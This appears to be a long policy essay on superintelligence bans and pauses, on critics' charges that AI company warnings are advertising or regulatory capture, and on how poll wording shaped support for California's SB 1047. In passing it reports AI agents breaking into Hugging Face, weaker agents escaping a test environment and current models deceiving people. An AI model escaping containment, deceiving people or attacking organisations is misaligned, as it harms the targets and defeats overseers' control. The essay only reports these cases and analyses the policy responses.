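Anyone who drafts a ban has to define something that does not exist yet. The obvious way is to define it by ability, for example as AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, as the Future of Life Institute's statement does. But a company might then learn that it had broken the law only after training and testing the model. Abilities are also uneven. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which no mathematician had managed in over 160 years, but a system that can do that can still be worse than an ordinary person at other work.

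The skills Irving lists make this problem worse. An AI system could be very good at hacking, persuasion, concealment and planning without beating people at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, so a law that covered only systems meeting that standard might permit the kind of system he fears.

The alternative is to ban something that inspectors can measure before a model exists, such as training runs above a certain size or the use of the newest models for AI research. MIRI's proposed international agreement takes this approach. It would limit the scale of training, and inspectors would check compliance by tracking AI chips. Such a rule is much easier to apply, but it could ban a large, harmless model and allow a small, dangerous one that was trained more efficiently.

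Either kind of ban changes the burden of proof. Under Amodei's proposal, officials could block a model only after finding that it posed an unacceptable risk. Under a ban, a legislature would already have decided that the whole category was too dangerous, so a prosecutor would only have to show that a company had built something in it. Evidence that the model was safe would not be a defence unless the law included an exception. A company that thought it could build superintelligence safely would have to persuade legislators to change the law.

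Legislators could instead let a company proceed if it made a convincing case that its model was safe, which seems close to what the pause letter asked for in 2023. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, also for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) argues against relying on this approach because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis while companies pressed them to approve. Westover expects that the auditors would usually give in and the companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

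Putting the burden of proof on companies therefore achieves little if auditors accept weak evidence. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes three abilities that developers need: making new AI capabilities safe, judging how risky they are, and holding back when necessary. Westover argues that a system of safety cases makes holding back depend on judging the risk, which people still do badly. He prefers blunter limits that apply now, such as barring companies from using models from the past six months for AI research.

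### Could anyone enforce a ban?

A ban could probably be enforced within one country, at least for now, although critics often call it unenforceable. Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, and they need huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. Irving made a similar point to Reed about reaching an agreement. The people who have to agree are the heads of the AI companies, the leaders of a couple of countries and potentially some people in China, not "some extremely enormous, impersonal sea of people".

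Enforcement across borders is harder, and even MIRI's agreement would currently lack the political support it needs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues point out in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American pause would at least leave Chinese companies with less to copy or steal.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) adds that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He argues that this advantage will matter more as AI does more of the research, because extra chips will then act like extra researchers. This supports a slowdown better than a ban, because chips that a ban keeps out of AI research do not extend anyone's lead. The United States could still use them to catch up if it resumed the research.

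The objection is strongest against long bans. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power and inspecting smaller facilities. They might enforce a two-year ban mainly by watching the largest data centres, but they could not enforce a ban lasting until 2040 that way. Unfortunately, the people most worried about alignment think that solving it will take the longer period.

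### The benefits people would lose

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, each year of delay means a great many deaths that AI could have prevented.

About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. If superintelligence ended all deaths from the day it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, a one-year delay would lead to the deaths of roughly 0.75% of the people alive today. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A 13-year delay would have to reduce the risk by about 10 percentage points.

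Irving, who puts the risk at 50%, could easily think that a 13-year delay would reduce it by 10 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% could not, because it is already below 10%. Both might accept a delay of a year or two. Counting future generations and taking a more realistic view of how quickly AI could end disease would both favour longer delays.

Another worry is that AI development might never restart after a pause. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on enormous investment, which depends on momentum. Investors who lost confidence during a pause might not return, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

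But wolajacy also expects chips to keep improving, if slowly, which would make restarting cheaper every year. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, thinks the danger of stopping for an extremely long time is low. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) compares the worry to that of a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. The comparison assumes that AI is already as dangerous as a fire, which wolajacy would deny. Still, people seem unlikely to forget about a technology that could cure most diseases.

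A delay that lasts longer than planned is easier to imagine. Leicht (2026) makes a related objection in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, that a country that pauses may have to resume later in a worse position. Like the worry about China, this objection applies mainly to a pause by one country.

### Proof in advance and learning by building

Another common reply is that no technology has been proved safe before it was built. That is true of aeroplanes and medicines, and a fair answer to anyone who demands certainty. But most of the people in this section ask for less than certainty. Lifland wants "high confidence", and Irving wants compelling evidence about one particular transition.

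Other industries have to show some evidence of safety before they sell anything. A drug company tries a new medicine on a small number of volunteers before thousands of patients take it. If the trial goes badly, few people are hurt, and the company learns from it. Nobody knows how to run a small trial of a superintelligence that might escape and copy itself. Weaker agents have already escaped from a test environment. The comparison with ordinary technologies therefore supports the builders' case less than it first appears to. But it also exposes a gap in their opponents' case, because a company could not know whether it had met a standard of "high confidence".

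The best objection to stopping is that people learn how to make AI safe by building it. *AI pause will likely backfire*, a 2023 essay, cites the years before GPT-3 as evidence. Until 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran toy experiments. The essay calls that work mostly a failure and adds that MIRI, then a leader in the field, has admitted this about its own research. If research went badly without capable models, it might go badly again during a pause.

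This argument against pausing was stronger in 2019 than it is now. If the training of new models stopped today, researchers could still study existing models that can deceive people and attack companies. Larsen and Dean's proposal would even give safety researchers more computing power to do so. Researchers might run out of useful things to learn from existing models after some years, but nobody suggests they are close to that point.

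Some problems may appear only in more capable systems, and for those the objection is right that studying old models won't be enough. Irving's worry also applies here, because the step from human-level to superhuman AI is where people may lose the ability to check what a model has learned. Building the next model is a good way to learn from mistakes as long as people survive them and can still correct them. If some mistakes are fatal, researchers need to know roughly which step is dangerous before they take it, and they currently don't know that.

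## Are company warnings a way to sell products and shape regulation?

Outsiders who want to know how dangerous the next AI model might be depend largely on what its developer tells them. Many critics distrust developers' warnings because developers also sell the models and lobby the governments that might regulate them. Critics make four charges, often without separating them: that the warnings advertise how powerful the products are, encourage rules that hurt smaller rivals, make the companies look like the natural judges of safety, and make superintelligence seem inevitable. Each charge needs different evidence, so a reader can accept one and reject the rest.

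### Warnings as advertising

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that depends on hype. He was accusing technology's critics, not companies. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) explains that he thought critics often exaggerate what a technology can do to make it seem more dangerous.

*To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating AI products that cannot do what their makers claim, gives the example of Senator Jeff Merkley, who worried that governments could use emotion recognition software to identify dissidents very accurately. If the software can't read emotions reliably, he was repeating the manufacturers' sales pitch. His warning also did nothing to help job applicants whom the same software misjudges.

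Other writers directed the charge at the AI industry. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, a podcast episode with Vinsel, described predictions of technological ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something". *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that describing AI in human terms helps create the misunderstandings that hype depends on. Amodei used such terms in September when he called the agents that attacked Hugging Face a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. The attack was real, but his description makes the software agents sound like soldiers.

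Nobody seems to have published internal documents in which marketing staff planned the companies' warnings, or a study showing that customers pay more after hearing them. Either would be good evidence that the warnings are a way to sell products. Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but that doesn't show that the headlines made people more willing to buy it.

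Sales figures give little support to the charge that company warnings are a way to sell products. In August, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. The report attributed the growth to strong demand for the company's coding tools. A software firm can find out whether a coding tool works by trying it for a week, so it has little need to infer the tool's quality from a warning about extinction.

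Investors are a more plausible audience, because they pay for what a company might become. If a company is building humanity's last invention, ordinary measures of profit may no longer matter. Karpf noted that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. The sale took place on 19 November, according to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

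The timing is suspicious but hard to interpret. Telling investors that the whole industry should improve its products more slowly seems unlikely to raise a share price, unless they take it as proof of how powerful the products are. Amodei and Altman had also been giving similar warnings for years, so a share sale in 2026 can't explain why they started. Karpf's more limited conclusion, that Amodei's concern is genuine but he is "not worried enough to delay going public", seems fair.

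At least one prominent investor thinks the warnings are bad for business, which is evidence against the view that they work as advertising. In August, Gavin Baker complained on the podcast All-In that Amodei was feeding the public's dislike of AI, which had helped to turn communities against data centres, and he asked for a more positive image. Amodei replied that the dislike came from a "crisis of trust" that no "glitzy marketing campaign" would end.

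### Rules that hurt smaller rivals

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the accusation "a convenient line" for people who want faster AI development.

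The mechanism Sacks describes occurs in other industries. Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every company $5 million a year. A company with $5 billion in revenue would hardly be affected, while one with $10 million would probably close. The best evidence is therefore the text of the laws Anthropic supports, especially which companies they cover.

On that test, Sacks's version of the charge does badly. Anthropic backed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) pointed out that the law exempts any company with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. Anthropic had also opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, even though the ban would have spared it from state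 rules. The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

However, the exemption mostly protects companies that don't compete with Anthropic. Amodei wrote in the same statement that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers. Its serious rivals include Google, which can afford the paperwork, and developers of cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Some of Amodei's later proposals would burden that second group. In July 2026 he called for mandatory testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release, with exemptions for less capable models from startups and universities. He also wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, Quartz (2026) reported. Both ideas have a safety rationale, since nobody can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have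 downloaded it. But both would also hurt companies that undercut Anthropic's prices, so we can't tell from Amodei's support for them whether he cares more about safety or market share.

In August Sacks repeated the charge and said that Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues. Kahn replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. Big chains probably find food safety laws easier to follow, but these laws make customers better off, so a law can be worth having even if it helps large companies a little.

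Lobbying records are another source of evidence. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports figures that the Financial Times took from public filings.

| Company | Federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | About $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
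| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

OpenAI and Anthropic together spent a record $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter, and Anthropic alone spent more than the chipmaker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Their spending is growing fast but is small by the industry's standards. Eleven technology companies and their trade associations spent $20 million in the first quarter, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, more than any other large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Meta's chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown, so the biggest spenders are not necessarily the companies that warn the most.

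The spending totals also don't show what the lobbyists asked for. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) links a third-quarter rise in spending to the prospect of greater regulation, but companies spend more at such times whether they want the regulation or not.

Anthropic has spent far more on elections than on lobbying. The New York Post reported that it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a political committee that can raise unlimited sums (Earle 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). That is more than eleven times what it spent on lobbying in the first half of the year. In one contest between two New York Democrats, groups affiliated with Anthropic backed Alex Bores with a $10 million effort. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who benefited from attacks on Bores by Leading the Future, a group linked to OpenAI. The heads of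 both companies had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but their shared warning did not reflect a shared political strategy. The donations do show that Anthropic works hard to get the rules it wants.

Kayser-Bril (2026) makes nearly the opposite accusation to Sacks's in an essay for AlgorithmWatch, *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, arguing that AI executives talk about future catastrophes so that present harms look small and regulators leave them alone. Kayser-Bril thinks this is a better method than the one tobacco executives chose at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953, when they decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril also notes that even the nuclear industry always minimised its risks.

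Both accusations could be true if the companies want rules about distant dangers instead of rules about discrimination or deepfakes. But Kayser-Bril's case is based on the order of events and not on company documents. Official lists of AI risks from 2016 and 2021 did not include the collapse of society. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the sentence about extinction and praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

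This sequence has two problems. Kayser-Bril treats the March 2023 pause letter as part of the executives' strategy, although a nonprofit wrote it and leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected it. Talk of catastrophe also brought the companies some new obligations. President Biden's 2023 order placed its most forceful requirements on developers of the largest models, and the AI Act has a section on the risks of such models. If the companies talked about extinction to keep regulators away, the strategy partly backfired.

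Suspicion about competition is most reasonable in the case of a coordinated slowdown. Amodei wrote that a slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly. Such an agreement could save each company billions of dollars on training while its customers waited longer for better models. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggested that spending billions on a race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". This does not prove that the companies want to slow down to save money, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the pace.

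### The companies as judges of their own safety

Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, but still objects to letting him design the rules. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

Karpf's main example is the plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei cited the government supervisors inside some banks as a precedent, but Karpf answers that they have influence only because the state requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. He says he keeps seeing advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic that pay around $400,000. He argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there, while an evaluator on the same pay would depend on the company's own funders. He expects the result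 to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

Karpf overstates his case when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself. The September essay called on governments to require evaluators at the other frontier companies, and the November essay proposed letting officials block a model. The problem of pay would remain even under such a law. Useful evidence would include who can dismiss the evaluators and whether they can publish without permission. The record so far is mixed. Karpf cites a blogger, SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Yet METR published its account of the Hugging Face attack even though the account was embarrassing for OpenAI.

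In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) examined how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They searched the companies' websites for seven words, including "harm", "trust" and "accountability", and kept 75 documents, all from July 2025 or earlier: 38 updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. Two of the researchers developed labels for the topics and language, and the first author then applied them to every document. They call the method critical discourse analysis, which means reading texts closely for how they establish power.

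They found that the companies spread responsibility across themselves, users, governments and civil society, but seldom made clear who would face consequences if an AI system hurt somebody. The companies welcomed only limited regulation. Anthropic wanted it to be "as surgical as possible", and Google urged governments to be cautious about liability. OpenAI's charter comes closest to what Karpf fears, because it implies that only people who build the most capable AI are qualified to guide it. In the charter, OpenAI argues that it must be at the cutting edge of AI to deal with the technology's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

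De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings are interpretive and can't be generalised, and that they did not measure how audiences respond. The lack of a comparison with other industries is a bigger weakness, because airlines and drug companies probably avoid discussing legal blame on their websites too.

De and colleagues' method makes it hard for any document to count against their thesis. In one text, Google admits that relying on companies alone to set standards for some uses of AI would be "undemocratic". They read this as a way of reinforcing Google's authority over everything else. They also think that comparisons with nuclear power and aviation help to legitimise the companies. But government inspectors watch both industries closely, so a reader could just as easily conclude that AI needs inspectors too. The study is good evidence of what the companies leave vague, but weaker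 evidence of why they do so.

### Making superintelligence seem inevitable

O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, makes parts of all four charges in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema. His most original charge is about what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". When technology leaders say that nobody can stop progress, he writes, they mean "you can't stop us". In his account, executives repeat that human-level AI is coming whether anyone likes it or not. Investors, young researchers and governments act on the prediction, so money and talent flow to the largest models and other kinds of AI research get too little of both. Acting on the prediction therefore makes it more accurate.

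He thinks the vocabulary helps, because treating alignment as the central problem means assuming that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. Predicted dates also help, because five to twenty years is close enough to justify huge investments and far enough away to put off accountability.

Many texts, such as Wang's essay for Meta, assume that superintelligence will be built. It is hard to show that this language makes people give up on stopping its development, and some lawmakers cited Wang's essay in support of a ban.

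O'Sullivan treats the warning and the claim of inevitability as one story, but they can have opposite effects. A warning gives people a reason to act, unless they are also told that nobody can prevent the outcome. Campaigners for a ban repeat the warnings but deny that superintelligence is inevitable. The charge is therefore fair against a company that says others will build superintelligence anyway, but not against one that says only that it would be dangerous.

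O'Sullivan's claim in the essay that human-level AI always seems to be a couple of decades away is out of date, because experts have moved their forecasts much closer in recent years. His loop doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong, however, and would work even better if they were right.

O'Sullivan also lists remedies, including requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. The Future of Life Institute, which takes superintelligence far more seriously than he does, asks for much the same measures, so he and the people he criticises could support the same law.

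### Critics who doubt the premise

Some critics reject both the question of whether to build superintelligence and the question of how to build it safely, because both put superintelligence at the centre of the debate. The best-known example is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything, but through people's decisions to adopt them. It contrasts this view with the habit of treating AI as a separate species.

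They argue that a new invention affects the economy only after people turn it into products and organisations then change how they work to use them. Better models speed up only part of that process. A drug that AI designs in a day, for example, still needs years of clinical trials. They conclude that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, and that drastic measures against superintelligence could make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

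In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) made their position more explicitly conditional. He said that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, perhaps because AI begins to improve itself. He added that "we're not AI skeptics" and that he takes self-improvement seriously but does not worry much about it.

In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation that will test for a growing gap they see between two kinds of task. AI has improved rapidly at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as the year's mathematical proofs, but they see it falling behind on open-ended ones. In their early test of open-ended work, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents had written. They plan to repeat the test with newer models.

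Their disagreement with Amodei is now partly factual. He thinks AI has been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer of 2026. If that leads to the sort of break Narayanan described, their framework would, by its own terms, no longer apply.

Kapoor and colleagues also argue that AI chief executives and some of the industry's strongest critics share a worldview in which superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. This is a good description of how both sides talk about the effects of superintelligence. It is less fair to people who want a ban, since they think governments can decide whether anyone builds it.

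The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for the theory. A hospital has to adopt an AI system to benefit from it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face could harm the company without it adopting them. So slow adoption delays AI's benefits more reliably than this kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that they already recommend better defences.

*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes the logic on the grounds that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with past technologies. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that the question should instead be whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

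Calling AI "normal" is also a way of framing it. A review on the legal site Jotwell praised the label as clever and said it could catch on like a bumper sticker, partly because people would misinterpret it in useful ways. Narayanan finds the misunderstandings less useful, and had to explain in his talk that AI is not like a hammer or a toothbrush. In November, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) criticised the label in a lecture series on AI in education. The label can calm fears about superintelligence, but it can also suggest that schools have no reason to refuse a product.

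In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) went further than Narayanan and Kapoor and called the evidence for progress towards superhuman AI "flimsy". A year later, that description is no longer reasonable. He also worries that people who hear that today's systems are a few years from outthinking everyone may trust those systems with jobs they do badly, and this is still worth taking seriously. It is criti-hype in Vinsel's sense, and it can happen even when the speaker is sincere. Salvaggio thinks most people who worry about AI risk are sincere, and describes them as a group "not full of cynics and frauds".

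### The companies' defence

The companies did not invent these warnings, and people with nothing to sell, such as Hinton, Bengio and the researchers at MIRI, give stronger ones. O'Sullivan replies that the idea of superintelligence spread because a movement gave it money and access to power. That may be why so many officials have heard of it, but it doesn't explain why so many AI researchers gave extinction a substantial probability in the 2023 survey.

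Some safety commitments also cost money. In 2025 Amodei said that Anthropic was the only frontier company to restrict sales to Chinese-controlled firms, and that it gave up significant revenue as a result. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August. Anthropic later delayed a training run by at least six weeks. Neither company has said how much these decisions cost, but the amounts look small beside a sevenfold rise in revenue. The restriction on Chinese firms also fits Anthropic's wish to keep American companies ahead. Still, a company that cared only about sales would have made these decisions only if it expected to gain more in reputation than it lost.

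A company's warning can be true even if the company benefits from it. Outsiders could check the Hugging Face attack because the victim and METR both investigated it. They can't check a company's claim that an unreleased model is frighteningly capable, so the company's motives should count for more in judging that claim. Sceptics have interests as well. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and Baker invests in technology companies that a stricter law might affect.

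Staying silent about the risks would be worse than warning about them. The tobacco companies had evidence that their product killed people, and they spent decades creating doubt about that evidence. An AI executive who privately feared a catastrophe and told the public that everything was fine would be doing something similar. Critics who accuse the companies of fear-mongering should say what they would want an executive with those fears to do.

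Some critics say companies should give the warning and stop building AI models. The duty to warn justifies Amodei's essays, but to justify Anthropic's next model he needs the separate argument that a careful company does more good by taking part in the AI race than by staying out of it.

These defences don't answer Karpf's charge, which holds up best because he already grants most of them. A company can be sincere, be right about the danger and give up revenue, and still be the wrong party to decide whether its own product is safe. A narrower version of the charge about rivals also holds up, as a reason to look closely at what Anthropic wants for open-weight models and for agreements between competitors. Little evidence supports the charge about advertising. Karpf's alternative, which doesn't depend on knowing what Amodei really wants, is to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products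 cause. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could do much more of this with its existing powers.

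## Opinion polls that ask about the same proposal in different words

SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest AI models to make safety plans. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that ignored its own plan or fell short of the industry's best practices, if its model caused harm or imminently threatened public safety. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. While legislators were debating it, supporters and opponents both published polls, and Californians seemed strongly for the bill in some and clearly against it in another.

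### Two descriptions of SB 1047

In July 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that campaigns for stricter AI rules, found that 59% of Californians supported SB 1047 and 20% opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) includes the questions. A month later the polling firm Bold Decision found 28% in favour and 46% against, and the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicised the result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) gives the full wording. Net support (the share in favour minus the share against) was +39 points in the first poll and −18 in the second, a difference of 57 points.

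| | AI Policy Institute | Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| What the bill would do | Make developers of advanced AI test for safety, and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take "appropriate precautions" | Create a state agency to determine how companies can develop AI, and potentially fine "small startup companies" tens of millions of dollars for not following orders from "state bureaucrats" |
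| Arguments for it | AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the state must ensure that developers take precautions | None |
| Arguments against it | It would harm innovation, create red tape, drive companies away and hit small and open-source developers hardest; its supporters are "fear mongering" | "Burdensome regulations" could drive companies, investment and jobs out of California |
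| Sample | 1,000 Californians, 9 July | 1,005 likely voters, 9–12 August |
| For / against / rest | 59% / 20% / 22% not sure | 28% / 46% / 26% neutral |

Respondents to both polls read that the bill might drive companies out of California. AIPI presented this as the opponents' argument and also gave the supporters' argument. Bold Decision gave no argument for the bill and didn't mention that it was about safety.

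The line about startups is misleading as well as one-sided. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on training a model, which was more than the estimate for any model known at the time. Few small startups can spend that much. Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen", meaning a question that tries to change opinions while appearing to measure them. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill's text on penalties. A Democratic strategist not involved with the bill was surprised that only 46% opposed it after a question like that.

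AIPI's wording had a milder slant. It described only duties that are hard to object to and left out the new state agency. It also attributed to the bill's opponents a charge of "fear mongering", which is more of an insult than an argument and may have made respondents less sympathetic to them. AIPI has said it wants to "gauge and shape public opinion", and a pollster with both aims will be tempted to let one interfere with the other.

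AIPI also asked separately about parts of the bill, and the answers give some idea of which words in the Chamber's version lowered support. Requiring safety measures for advanced models was very popular, with 74% for and 5% against. The new state agency, which the Chamber's description mentioned first, was the least popular part, but even it had 53% for and 13% against. Mentioning the agency therefore can't have turned people against the bill by itself. The mentions of fines on startups and lost jobs probably lowered support more.

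### How much of the gap came from the wording?

Californians weren't randomly assigned to one description or the other, so the 57-point difference can't all be attributed to the wording. The two polls also differed in their dates, samples and answer options, and in what respondents read beforehand. Just before the question about SB 1047, Bold Decision told people that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs within five years. The state had roughly 18 million jobs at the time. The poll then asked for their view of the bill "given everything you just read".

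Some of these explanations are easy to rule out. With samples of this size, chance differences in who answered could plausibly produce a gap of about ten points, but not 57. The month's delay doesn't explain it either, because AIPI found 65% support in early August and 70% later that month. The Chamber interviewed only likely voters, but that doesn't explain the gap, because another poll of likely voters in September found 62% support.

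The remaining possible explanations are the questionnaire and how each firm recruited people. Recruitment can matter a good deal, as two national polls from 2023 show. In January, Monmouth University asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs and medical devices, and found 55% for and 41% against. In April, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked the question in almost the same words and found 70% for and 21% against. Net support was 35 points higher in the second poll. The public may have become more worried in those three months, which included the release of GPT-4 and the pause letter, or the two samples may have contained different sorts of people.

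The Chamber's questionnaire is still the most likely cause of most of the gap over SB 1047, but these polls can't show whether it accounts for 30 of the 57 points or 55. Measuring its effect would take a single survey with random assignment.

### The poll that a supporter and a critic wrote together

After people criticised earlier polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), its director, Daniel Colson, wrote a new one with Dean Ball, a policy analyst then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Ball opposed the bill, SB 1047, and later objected to the 2025 statement on superintelligence. They surveyed 1,018 likely California voters on 13 and 14 September 2024. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* gives the results.

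Their question was more complete than the two earlier ones. It mentioned safety protocols, audits, the new state board and the attorney general's power to sue. It also included opponents' fear that the bill would concentrate power in the AI industry by harming open-source AI, which they thought essential for competition and even for safety research, and supporters' concerns about cyberattacks and biological weapons. With this wording, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Net support was +37, almost the same as in July.

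This shows fairly clearly that the majority for SB 1047 did not depend on AIPI's own description of the bill, because a majority still supported it under a description that a critic had helped write before anyone knew the results. Agreeing on the wording in advance is a good method, but oddly, few people on either side have copied it.

It is weaker evidence of how firm the support was. In a later question, respondents read further arguments from both sides, and 54% agreed more with the supporters and 28% with the opponents. Another question named supporters, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the Los Angeles Times, and critics, including Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. On that question, 48% sided with the supporters and 33% with the critics. Across the three questions, the supporters' lead fell from 37 points to 26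 and then to 15.

Most of the last drop came from Democrats. Their agreement with the supporters fell from 61% to 50% once they read the names, while Republicans' agreement barely changed, from 46% to 47%. Pelosi and Breed are both Democrats, so many voters were probably following politicians they trusted. The questions also differed in their arguments, so the names may not explain the whole drop.

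Ball's objections also differed from the Chamber's. Colson and Ball did not ask about fines, bureaucrats or jobs leaving the state. The Chamber's question is a bad measure of what Californians thought of SB 1047, but it may reasonably indicate what they would have thought after a month of unanswered hostile advertising.

The polls also seemed to conflict over who should make the rules, but someone can prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress does nothing. In the Chamber's survey, 51% thought policies for safe AI were best addressed at the federal level and 25% at the state level, which Rosenblatt presented as a preference for leaving the issue to Washington. Colson and Ball asked what should happen if Congress did nothing, and 47% wanted California to take the lead, while 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI.

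### Agreement and forced choice

The format of a question can affect answers as much as its word choice. Many pollsters read out a statement and ask whether people agree. Some respondents agree with almost any plausible statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Researchers call this acquiescence. In an American experiment of the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that about 60% of one group agreed that individuals were more to blame than social conditions for crime, while about 57% of a comparable group agreed with the opposite statement.

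The AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters nationwide to agree or disagree with a series of statements on 10 and 11 June 2026. In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute reported that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, probably raised the 82% figure but can't explain all of it. If a fifth of the whole sample had agreed only out of habit and really disagreed, the result would still be 62% to 28% in favour.

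The usual remedy is a forced choice, in which people have to pick one of two positions. This prevents acquiescence because nobody can agree with both. But the answer then depends on which alternative the pollster offers, as the same survey clearly shows.

| What likely voters chose between, June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards, or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
| Mandatory safety standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% to 21% |
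| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% to 17% |
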